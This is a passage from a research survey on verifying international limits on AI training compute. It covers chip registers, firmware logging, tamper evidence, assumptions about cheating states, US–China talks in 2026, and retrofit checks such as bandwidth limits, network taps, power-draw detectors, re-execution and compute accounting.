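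The 30% figure is only an illustration. A state with enough unregistered chips for the whole run would have a strong incentive to use them, and the inspections then could not detect the run. The right figure depends on how many unregistered chips a state has, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate alone ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

Public statistics cannot substitute for a register. Epoch AI estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. It covers only the largest chip designers, and most of its figures could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. That is accurate enough to plan the size of an inspectorate. But if a register of 22 million H100-equivalents were only 1% short, it would omit 220,000, enough to perform 10^26 operations in less than eleven days at half speed.

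### Working logs on every chip

Shavit acknowledges that the logging would not cover every chip. Some chips would be exempt because the firmware cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and schools and small laboratories might also need exemptions. The guarantee would apply only to the chips that the Prover lets the Verifier monitor, though the Verifier would press to monitor a larger share of chips over time.

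Even a small exemption can leave enough chips unmonitored for a violation. In the example with 100,000 chips, exempting 1% would leave 1,000 unmonitored, and those could complete the forbidden run in under four months at full speed. The calculated chance of detection would still be 90%, because the formula applies only to the other 99,000 chips.

On monitored chips, the firmware must find the weights in memory, but different training programs put them in different places. One solution is to log a copy of the running program as well and work out afterwards where it kept the weights. The hardware must also reject any firmware that lacks the logging function, including versions approved before the agreement. A Prover could still delay installing the logging firmware until shortly before an inspection, so chips may have to prove earlier that they have installed it. For chips without the necessary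 security hardware, Shavit suggests permanently attaching a separate processor that has it.

A state might also have help from the chipmaker. Shavit mentions that the company that writes the firmware could build in a secret way to turn off the logging, and that a state could sabotage the chips in the supply chain. Publishing the design of the security components would let the Verifier look for such flaws, but Shavit treats supply-chain attacks in general as an unsolved problem outside the paper's scope.

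If one log in ten failed at random, inspectors could compensate by examining about 11% more chips. But a secret switch that disabled logging would affect every chip in the forbidden run at once, so examining more chips would only turn up more empty logs.

### Tampering that inspectors can see

Shavit accepts that a state with unlimited physical access to its own chips can defeat their security features, so the design relies on the attack leaving marks. Shavit argues that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that would be almost impossible to hide from a later inspection, particularly if manufacturers add packaging that shows when someone has opened it.

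If inspectors overlooked half of the altered chips at random, they would need 1,543 inspections in the worked example instead of 771. But a government laboratory that found an attack without visible traces could use it on all 314 chips. The claim that "most" attacks leave marks is therefore a weak basis for the calculation, because a well-resourced Prover needs only one attack that does not. The paper reports no trial in which inspectors looked for expertly altered AI chips, so there is no measured success rate to put into the formula.

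Inspectors could also mistake ordinary wear for tampering. If they did so on one chip in 10,000, the 17,000 inspections for a limit of 10^26 would produce about two false alarms a year. The 1.7 million inspections for a limit of 10^24 would produce about 170, and someone would have to investigate each one.

The calculation also assumes that the Prover hands over every chip the inspectors select. At a 90% detection probability, the 771 sampled chips in the example would include only 2.3 incriminating ones on average, and the Prover would know which they were. It could report those two or three as destroyed. Shavit proposes an investigation when a large number of chips are lost or damaged beyond recognition, but two or three missing chips would not trigger one. To counter this, the Verifier would have to treat every missing chip in the sample as a possible violation, which would lead to more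 disputes over genuine breakdowns.

### A test for false transcripts

Once an inspector has found an incriminating hash, the Prover's last defence is to invent an innocent history for it. It might present one long run as a series of short ones, each supposedly starting from weights that happened to resemble the previous run's final weights. Shavit would block this trick by requiring every run to start from random weights that the Verifier can reproduce from a short code.

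Blocking all such tricks requires what Shavit calls a proof of training transcript. This test must accept a genuine transcript with high probability, even though tiny hardware differences mean that repeating the same training never gives exactly the same weights. It must reject a transcript whose data or settings differ substantially from the real ones, unless the forger uses more than some very large amount of computing time. It must also take little computation to run. Shavit leaves finding such a test to future work. The closest existing technique, proof of learning, lets developers show that they trained a model themselves, but other researchers had already found ways to fool it by 2023. Shavit's version is harder to achieve, because the forger knows the true history of the run and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training.

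The Verifier has some advantages too. The Prover must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests it will face, and the Verifier can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods. The chip could also log a hash of the settings and training data before the run begins. The Prover would then have to commit to any false history before knowing which weights the snapshots would capture. Shavit sees no obvious way to extend this early logging to reinforcement learning in which the training data emerges only as the model learns. Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training frontier models, so this gap matters more than it did in 2023.

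If the test missed one forgery in five, the chance of detection would fall from 90% to 72% (0.9 × 0.8), even if the register, the logs and the tamper checks all worked perfectly. All the snapshots from one run share one history, so a single good forgery would explain every one of them. The chance would fall only to 84% if, as the formula's logic might suggest, each incriminating chip gave the test a fresh chance to catch the forgery.

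## How hostile are the parties assumed to be?

A Prover that forges transcripts or reports an incriminating chip as destroyed is trying to cheat undetected. Other states might comply with the agreement or break it openly. The checks a Verifier needs depend on which kind of state it faces.

### Cooperative, covert and openly hostile parties

A cooperative party keeps to the agreement and wants the other side to know it. Its records are accurate apart from honest mistakes. The main difficulty is showing what its chips did without giving away model weights, customer data or military secrets.

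An openly hostile party doesn't care whether it gets caught, so it can attack the monitoring equipment as often as it likes or order the inspectors out. Verification can reveal this to the other side but cannot prevent it.

Cryptographers who design protocols for computing a joint result from the private data of parties who distrust each other have usually made one of two assumptions. Either everyone follows the protocol and merely tries to learn too much from the messages, or a party might do anything at all. Protocols that withstood any behaviour were much slower. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, a 2007 paper by Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, introduced a standard between these two. A covert adversary may depart from the protocol in any way, but if it cheats, the honest parties must detect this with at least a certain probability. That is enough when the consequences of being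 caught are serious enough to deter cheating, as they often are in business and politics. Harack and colleagues, who adopt the model for states, summarise it as "they'll cheat if they can get away with it".

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, an online working draft that proposes a monitoring system for existing data centres, explains why assuming a covert adversary helps the Verifier. A covert adversary loses if it is exposed even once, whereas an openly hostile attacker can fail many times and needs to succeed only once. If each day of a forbidden training run carries an independent 1% chance of exposure, the chance of catching the run is 63% after 100 days and about 90% after 230. If an openly hostile party instead attacks a monitoring device, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, it has a 63% chance of having broken the device after 100 attempts.

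A state could reduce this advantage by building a copy of the monitoring system and secretly testing attacks until one worked reliably. An attack that worked on the first day would then probably work on all 100, so the days would no longer be separate chances of exposure. The draft acknowledges this problem and responds with several different layers of defence, all of which the state would have to defeat at once each time it cheated.

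### When the covert model fails

A government that is ready to leave the agreement, unlike a covert adversary, does not have to care about appearing compliant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal the following month, and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. A state that left an AI agreement could act much faster, because its chips would already be running in its own data centres. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At half speed, these could perform 10^26 operations in about a day and 10^27 in eleven days. Even perfect monitoring of declared chips would give the other side only that much warning, unless the agreement also limited how many chips each state could keep.

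The prospect of future dealings can discourage withdrawal. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Cooperation can last if the players expect to meet again and can quickly detect and punish cheating. A government that expected one secret training run to decide the competition permanently would have little reason to value later rounds.

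The model also fails if a cheater can pass off evidence of cheating as a technical fault. When a recorded hash does not match, the cause might be a forged record, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. *A system overview* calls this the attribution problem. If the Verifier routinely accepts technical excuses, cheating becomes less risky, but if it treats every error as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse.

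Normal faults could hide substantial cheating. Suppose inspectors check 10,000 records a month and faults spoil one record in 1,000. They would expect about ten mismatches, and anything from four to sixteen would be unremarkable, so three more from a Prover's forgeries would not stand out. If the inspectors had sampled 1% of all records, those three would correspond to about 300 forgeries. The Verifier would therefore learn little from the total and would have to find the cause of each mismatch. *A system overview* recommends testing the equipment in advance to learn which faults are typical. It also recommends that the parties agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that always ends in a finding of either error or malice. The draft does not supply such a procedure and invites suggestions from readers.

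### What the studies assume

Most of the studies assume both extensive access and determined cheating. The table compares the access each design needs with the cheating it is meant to detect.

| Study | Access the Prover must grant | Cheating the Prover may attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Logging firmware on its chips, inspection of sampled chips, transcripts of training runs | Tampering with chips, forging transcripts |
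| Wasil and colleagues | None for five methods; inspections or help from chipmakers for the other five | Hiding data centres and training runs |
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspections, cameras and, for some methods, temporary access to code | Covert training by a well-resourced state, perhaps spread over many sites |
| Baker and colleagues | Declarations of its data centres and their work, and the means to check them | Concealing violations at declared or secret sites |
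| Harack and colleagues | Verification hardware in its data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides vet | Any evasion it expects to keep secret |
| *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* | Monitoring devices, sensors, inspections and a watch on everyone who enters | Covert attacks by a government and all its companies |

Shih and colleagues come closest to assuming that the parties cooperate, since they present verification as a way for countries to pursue commitments they already share. None of the designs in the table could make an openly hostile state comply, but the five methods in Wasil and colleagues' survey that work without consent, such as satellite imaging, would still provide information after inspectors left.

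Scher and Thiergart explicitly assume "substantial political will", which they define as committed support from key decision-makers for international cooperation against major AI risks. They also assume that governments play a major role in AI development and that the attempts to evade verification come from well-resourced states. Because those attempts would be covert, Scher and Thiergart expect a violator to avoid large data centres and spread its training over many smaller ones, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

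Harack and colleagues make four assumptions that they call pessimistic:

- Developers can train a large model across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency, so the rules have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.
- Algorithms may improve rapidly, which would greatly increase what a given amount of compute can achieve.
- Militaries, intelligence agencies and other security-sensitive institutions will use AI for secret purposes.
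- Future treaties may have to regulate even these very sensitive uses in detail, so verification has to be compatible with secrecy.

They intend their proposals to work even if all four are true. The first two would make violations easier, and the last two would make inspection harder. The four do not include a major state refusing to install the verification hardware. Harack and colleagues address that possibility in their closing remarks, where they write that their optimistic predictions require political will. Without it, they expect AI computations to "remain largely unverifiable".

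*A system overview* makes the most extreme assumption about the Prover, treating it as a government that colludes with all the companies in its country and has the most advanced hacking abilities in the world. Under this assumption, an American company's report to the American government and an American chipmaker's security certificate are both worthless to China as evidence. The draft therefore advises each side to distrust any computer chip it did not make. It makes the same assumption about the Verifier, which may use the inspections to steal weights, code and training data.

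Even if a government colludes with its companies, some employees may still speak out. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and thousands of people may know about a large training project. Harack and colleagues are more cautious, and regard evidence from personnel as a useful addition but too unreliable to support an agreement by itself.

### Would a state that admits inspectors also cheat?

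A government might open its data centres to a rival, pay for the monitoring equipment and still carry out a large forbidden training run, because it can sincerely want an agreement and also want to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player prefers mutual restraint to mutual competition, but would most like only the other player to show restraint. Support among key decision-makers may also be incomplete or temporary. An intelligence agency might run its own project, or a new government might inherit a treaty it dislikes.

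A state can also grant access in one place and cheat in another, as Iraq did before the 1991 Gulf War. IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq secretly tried to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same research centre. Harack and colleagues describe the general problem as an uneven burden of proof. A state can easily show inspectors a site that exists, but it is very hard to show that there are no others.

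Harack and colleagues point out that a country has a finite number of chips, so the more of them inspectors can account for, the fewer remain for secret work. Money and skilled staff are also limited. But a serious violation may need only a small share of a country's chips. If a state with 2.2 million H100-equivalents opened 95% of them to inspection, the hidden 5%, running at half speed, could still exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling by a factor of 100 in three weeks.

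A state's willingness to accept inspections is evidence about its intentions. A government planning a violation would have reason to avoid strict terms, since inspectors who counted its declared chips might notice that some were missing. The evidence is weaker when the government can set up a hidden site that inspections would not cover.

The two assumptions are compatible, but one is cautious and the other is optimistic. It is cautious to assume that a cheater would be skilled, because a system that can catch a skilled cheater should also catch a clumsy one. The assumption of broad access is optimistic, because a system designed for full access may not work at all with half of it. Harack and colleagues call their assumptions pessimistic, but this applies to the technology and the secrecy of military work, not to whether governments will cooperate. That cooperation would also have to begin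 early, as they estimate that serious work on installing such a system would have to start at least a year, and perhaps several years, before full-scale verification was possible.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Access is especially hard to get from the states that most need checking. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained why in a 2020 article, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Rivals could save money by agreeing to limit their arms, but few do. Each side needs to see enough of the other's forces to confirm compliance, but what it sees may also help it win a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness reveals cheating without endangering the inspected state, and between bitter rivals there may be no such level.

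Harack and colleagues give several examples of how verification can expose secrets. Inspectors who visit a military base to count nuclear weapons may also learn how to attack it. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors in the 1990s because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime. He seemed to be hiding weapons, and before the 2003 invasion American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq still had them. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because effective checks would expose the trade secrets of biotechnology companies. States accepted a treaty without one because the great powers thought that secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Harack and colleagues expect governments to demand much more certainty about AI, since it may be far more valuable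 strategically.

They identify three things that determine how severe the trade-off is: how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond whether a party is complying, and how much the rival already knows from its own satellites and spies. Information about AI data centres could be very sensitive. If a military depends on its AI chips, a rival could use a list of their locations to choose targets. Harack and colleagues suggest looking into data centres built in containers, which the parties would inspect and fit with monitoring equipment before the owner moved them to undisclosed places. The Verifier would then know what the chips were doing but not where they were. The report's broader aim is equipment that reveals only whether a computation obeyed the rules. If it worked perfectly, it would remove the trade-off, but the authors accept that no real system will be perfect.

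Daley applied Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI in August 2026. Daley imagines an agreement to declare large training runs, under which laboratories and cloud companies keep records that show any tampering. A jointly run secretariat compares these records with chip inventories and can request access to a site if something looks wrong. Daley argues that solving one problem can make another worse. Restricting the records to protect secrets leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand further inspections. Better AI tools for analysing the records would find more violations but also extract more secrets. For instance, a log of chip use might show a rival when a laboratory had started its next big model.

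This argument weakens the case for studying very hostile parties while assuming they would consent. The more a government fears its rival, the more proof of compliance it will want, and the less it will want to reveal about itself. Daley acknowledges that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists", and that the analysis assumes, without trying to show, that both countries would benefit from some agreement.

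### What the United States and China had agreed by late 2026

American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents to their Chinese counterparts in New York on 20 September 2026 but kept export controls on AI chips out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Six days later, after a summit in Washington, both sides announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session planned for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026).

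In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nine days later, President Donald Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two countries made a similar statement in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the new commitment will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

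None of these commitments requires either country to declare its chips, report a training run or admit an inspector. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the dialogue and the incident channel have no means of verification or enforcement and would not slow AI development in either country. Lonergan therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. They are evidence that the governments can cooperate when they have to give up little, whereas Scher and Thiergart assume that leaders have the political will to accept limits on their own programmes and let a rival check them.

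The evidence from 2026 about whether the United States and China would cooperate is mostly discouraging, particularly on the American side. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the November summit he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Xi's appeal also does not show that China would admit foreign inspectors.

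Personal relations between Trump and Xi were warm. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Shenzhen meeting was their third of the year and that they expected to meet again in Miami in December. Unofficial cooperation has gone further than official cooperation. For example, Chinese and Western researchers wrote Shih and colleagues' November paper together. Such work could shorten the delay if the governments later decided they wanted limits.

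## Which checks could be added to existing chips and data centres?

Tens of millions of H100-equivalents are already in use, and their security features were not designed to withstand a government that owns the data centre. If states agreed on a compute cap soon, they would have to monitor these chips with a retrofit, which is verification equipment added to chips or data centres already in operation. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that installation should take weeks or months and the equipment should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

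A compute cap restricts training but still allows inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Both use the same chips, so most retrofits have to either tell them apart or make training impractical without stopping inference.

### Counting chips and keeping them in view

In the simplest check, inspectors count the chips in a declared data centre and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin at once. Inspectors cannot tell from the count what the chips are computing, but other checks depend on the count because a meter or recording device covers only the chips connected to it.

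Seals can show whether someone has opened a server or a monitoring device. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) suggests embedding the Verifier's electronics in transparent resin full of reflective particles. Inspectors would keep a record of the particles' exact pattern. *A system overview* treats seals as a useful extra and relies mainly on cameras, sensors or guards.

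Inspectors could not open every server, so they would have to check a random sample, as in Shavit's design. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device, they would need to examine about 300 devices if 1% are altered and about 3,000 if 0.1% are, provided they recognise every alteration. More thorough examination, by opening servers, X-raying components or taking them apart destructively, would disrupt the data centre more. MIRI does not settle whether even destructive examination would give inspectors the advantage over a capable state.

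### Limits on bandwidth between groups of chips

In a large training run, each group of chips processes part of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The result, called a gradient, can fill many gigabytes. The groups have to combine their gradients before the next step, so they constantly exchange large amounts of data. Inference on text needs far less communication. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Chips within a group would keep their fast connections, but links outside the group would carry only enough data for text inference. The Verifier would need to inspect and monitor the cables but not to see any code.

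Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post from late 2025 or early 2026, estimates how limiting the data sent between server racks would affect the training and use of AI models. Fast cables between racks carry about 400 gigabytes a second. In late 2025 Google was processing 480 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a month on roughly three million H100-equivalents, which is about 6,000 tokens, or some 20 kilobytes, a second for a rack of 100. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second would leave room for this traffic, but sending a 10-gigabyte gradient would take 28 hours instead of a fortieth of a second. Frontier training needs at least thousands of such exchanges, and a thousand would take more than three years. Clymer thinks states could install secure limits of this kind with a year's preparation.

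The limit does not constrain what happens inside a group. At half their peak speed, 128 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about six months and reach the MIRI draft's post-training ceiling of 10^23 in 18 days. To enforce a cap that low, the Verifier would need smaller groups or additional checks.

Reinforcement learning is a further problem because it needs less communication than other training. It consists largely of inference, since the model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Clymer concludes that the simpler communication limits might hardly slow reinforcement learning.

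### Network taps

A network tap records what passes through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world compute hashes of the traffic. The Verifier receives only the hashes, and the Prover keeps the data. Later, the Verifier picks some of the hashes, and the Prover must send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Since the hashes already exist, the Prover cannot substitute different data. A gateway device removes information that someone could hide in the timing or format of the traffic.

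These records give the Verifier inputs and outputs to compare with the work the Prover declared, but on their own they do not prove that no training took place. An earlier version of the paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), explicitly leaves aside whether declared work complies with the rules and whether there are undeclared chips elsewhere. Baker and colleagues also consider taps on the connections between chips, which would record much more of a training run. However, they list as an open problem how to establish from this data that a cluster ran only the declared work.

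Taps work only if nearly all communication passes through them, so they require access to all the cabling and continuous physical security. MIRI surveys other physical ways data might leave a server rack and proposes limiting them to a few kilobits a second in total, which is much cheaper than blocking them completely. At five kilobits a second, copying a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take more than three years.

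The limit can be calculated with the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the maximum rate C at which a noisy channel can carry information:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the range of frequencies available, S the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. Metal enclosures and filters reduce S, and the Verifier can raise N by broadcasting noise of its own. To hold a channel with a range of one gigahertz to one kilobit a second, the signal must be weaker than about a millionth of the noise. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals ten billion times over a wide range of frequencies, though radio is only one of the channels to be blocked.

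MIRI estimates that the parts for a complete set of defences would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price. It based this figure on a three-week study of the literature, not on a working installation. In June 2026 Cankaya and colleagues had yet to build a device to demonstrate the taps, which they expected to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Power meters and other sensors

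A sensor clamped around a power cable can measure power use without relying on the Prover's chips or software to report it accurately. Training also tends to produce a recognisable pattern, because chips draw more power while computing than while exchanging gradients. In large runs this cycle repeats about once a second. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected that identifying chip activity from power use would be difficult against a determined state, but experiments published in 2026 are more encouraging.

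Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current drawn by a GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common type of AI chip). Their software distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for model families that were new to it. Its detection rate fell to between 48% and 88% for one form of disguised training, but adding a second test raised it to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, achieved 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU using measurements that the chips report about themselves. Their detection rate fell as low as 43% against the hardest disguise. Their method also relies on measurements from hardware that a hostile Prover controls.

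Both of these classifiers learned from examples of training. The method in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead learned only from recordings of permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, so the Verifier would not have to anticipate every disguise. Kimpson tested it on a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, using 23.4 hours of recordings. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second intervals that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

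The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but a usable system would need a far lower rate or an automatic way to resolve alarms. The test was also easier than a real inspection because the model had only 168 million weights and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapted to the detector.

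The method depends on a good recording of permitted work, and the Verifier needs temporary access to the Prover's chips to make one. If the recording leaves out a permitted activity, the monitor may raise alarms almost constantly, which the Verifier will notice. A contaminated recording is more dangerous because the monitor can then miss training without raising any false alarms. Kimpson recommends testing the monitor on known training. This test exposed one faulty setup, which flagged only 0.17% of the known training, but it does not expose every kind of contamination.

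A single power meter for a whole facility would be less intrusive than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. With at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate. The most effective disguise they tried escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the meter detected at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a 0.1% false alarm rate. In small training experiments, the disguise raised the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%.

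These results come from a mathematical model of a data centre, and the researchers chose some of its inference settings themselves. The meter detects a regular cycle, so other machinery with a similar cycle can trigger it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they become more technically similar.

### Running sampled work again

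Shavit's Verifier re-runs short stretches of training in a trusted cluster. This requires access to the code, data and weights. Re-running can also check declared inference. A match confirms that the declared work produces the declared result, but it does not show what else the chips were doing.

Two runs of the same computation may give slightly different results even if nobody cheats, because computers round after each addition and the total can therefore depend on the order of the additions. In the 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the extra digit. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, whereas adding 2 gives 16,777,218. AI chips perform huge numbers of additions in parallel, and the order can change with the software, the type of chip and the number of requests being processed together.

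*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a language model processed the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs. If the Verifier has to accept such variation, the Prover can make some changes to its work unnoticed. Karvonen and colleagues limit this by requiring both sides to use the same random seed, the number that determines the random choices a model makes while writing. More than 98% of tokens then matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three possibilities. With 300 tokens of output, the method could almost perfectly detect when a less precise version of the model had been substituted. Subtler changes were harder to detect when the two sides used different types of GPU.

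Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the variation was predictable. Repeated runs with the same hardware, software and number of simultaneous requests matched to the last bit, except in a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that exactly reproduced the arithmetic of four types of Nvidia chip. Most of the information needed stays fixed while a model is running, so the Prover would only have to record one extra number for each pass through the model. Any mismatch would then count as a failure, and the Prover could no longer attribute it to rounding.

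Both of these results are about inference. In training, each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so small differences can build up. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism*, a 2024 paper, describes a procedure in which an auditor repeats the training while controlling these differences. If the two results differ, the parties compare the weights saved halfway through training, then halfway through the half where the records first diverge, and so on. In a run of 100,000 steps, they would find the first disputed step after about 17 comparisons. But repeating a frontier training run would take roughly as much compute as the original, so states would probably check only short stretches, as Shavit proposed.

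Even exact arithmetic would not solve the problem of false training records, which Shavit left to future work. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed the problem as open and said researchers needed tests for code and data designed to deceive verifiers who re-run only part of a computation. Numerical advances since then make honest records easier to confirm but do not provide such tests.

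### Compute accounting

The Verifier can combine these checks by counting chip-hours. It multiplies the number of chips by the hours they were available, subtracts the chip-hours it has verified, and checks whether the remainder would be enough for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a data centre has 1,000 H100s and the Verifier examines a period of 100 days, or 2.4 million chip-hours. A training run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 560,000 chip-hours if the chips run at half their peak speed. If the Verifier confirms that permitted work used 80% of the chip-hours, 480,000 remain, which is too few for such a run. But if that estimate could be wrong by five percentage points, as many as 600,000 could remain, and the Verifier can't exclude a violation. To rule out the same run over the same period, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have to account for nearly 98% of its chip-hours.

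Power meters could help, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work a meter could rule out on Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. The energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25, mainly with the number format, so the same meter reading could mean a small amount of expensive arithmetic or a large amount of cheap arithmetic. They calculated the largest amount of hidden work that a meter could fail to exclude, as a share β of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format:

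β = the smaller of [h(r₁ − r₂) + ΔP/F] / r₃ and (1 − h)γ.

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₂ are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and r₃ is the lowest energy per hidden operation. ΔP is the uncertainty about the chip's background power, F is its peak speed, and γ is how many times faster hidden operations could run than declared ones. The first expression is the hidden work that the uncertainty about energy allows, and the second is the amount that would fit into the chip's spare time.

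In the worst case, h is 0.42 and both expressions equal 1.16, which is a cautious upper limit. Hidden work can exceed 100% of the declared capacity because the chip runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the declared 16-bit ones. In a trial, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity without using more energy than an honest run could have.

The table applies their results to the 1,000 H100s, which could perform 8.5 × 10^24 operations in 100 days at full speed. Each row adds a condition to those above it.

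| What the Verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it cannot exclude, as a share of capacity | Hidden work in the example, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy used and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-execution at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the language-model computations tested | 0.071 | 6.1 × 10^23 |
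| The chip was never in its lowest-power idle state | 0.059 | 5.0 × 10^23 |

Only the last two rows rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, and both rest on assumptions about what the Prover would do. With 2,000 chips instead of 1,000, even the last row would not quite rule it out. Re-execution helps only if the Verifier knows the chips' clock speed; otherwise β stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of measuring clock speed is ready for use. They tested individual chips of one type and relied on the chips' own energy counters, so errors might be larger in a real facility with external meters.

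### Thresholds for a working system

Clymer gives three measures, any one of which would probably slow training substantially with current algorithms:

- The Verifier accounts for more than 95% of the computation or memory on the monitored servers.
- The Verifier erases the servers' memory every few minutes.
- Re-execution leaves less than 0.01% of the output traffic available for hidden data.

The 95% threshold reflects Clymer's view that a state might conceal about 5% of its chips anyway, so a similar amount of hidden work on declared chips would add little. The 0.01% threshold is meant to leave too little capacity to send out the results of hidden work. With a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, it would allow ten bytes a second, or less than one megabyte a day.

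The Verifier can estimate how much memory the declared work should need and compare this with what the servers have. To check that it has erased the memory, the Verifier can make the chips fill that memory with specified random data and then request random pieces at short notice. Only a chip that has stored the data can answer quickly. A rack with 100 chips may have about 19,000 gigabytes of memory, and a one-gigabyte model would occupy only 0.005% of it, so the check has to cover more than 99.99% of the memory. Clymer thinks covering that much may be impractical.

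At the time of the post, Clymer knew of no prototype that had reached any of the thresholds. Prototypes of re-execution still left about 1% of the output unexplained, a hundred times the threshold. Clymer therefore considered it an open question whether states could quickly add effective checks to existing data centres. In a later note on the post, Clymer was more hopeful, writing that developing the measures at short notice was feasible and that researchers would probably build prototypes of some of them within months. Clymer singled out memory checks and re-execution as "probably workable".

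Research published since then partly supports this. Cankaya's exact reproduction of inference could in principle bring the unexplained output below 0.01%, but Cankaya demonstrated it on selected models and software, not in a data centre whose owner was trying to cheat. For computation, Kimpson and colleagues obtained a lowest figure of 5.9% of capacity, slightly above the 5% that Clymer would allow. They calculate that a trusted measurement of background power would reduce it to 3.0% if all their other conditions held. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) adapts tests of computation and memory to GPUs, but Kimpson and colleagues caution that tests requiring a chip to answer challenges run on the operator's untrusted hardware.

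AI companies have their own reasons to develop some of these methods. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that verifiable inference would help companies detect tampering by insiders. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that would prove which set of weights produced a given output.

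## Which checks need new chips or jointly trusted facilities?

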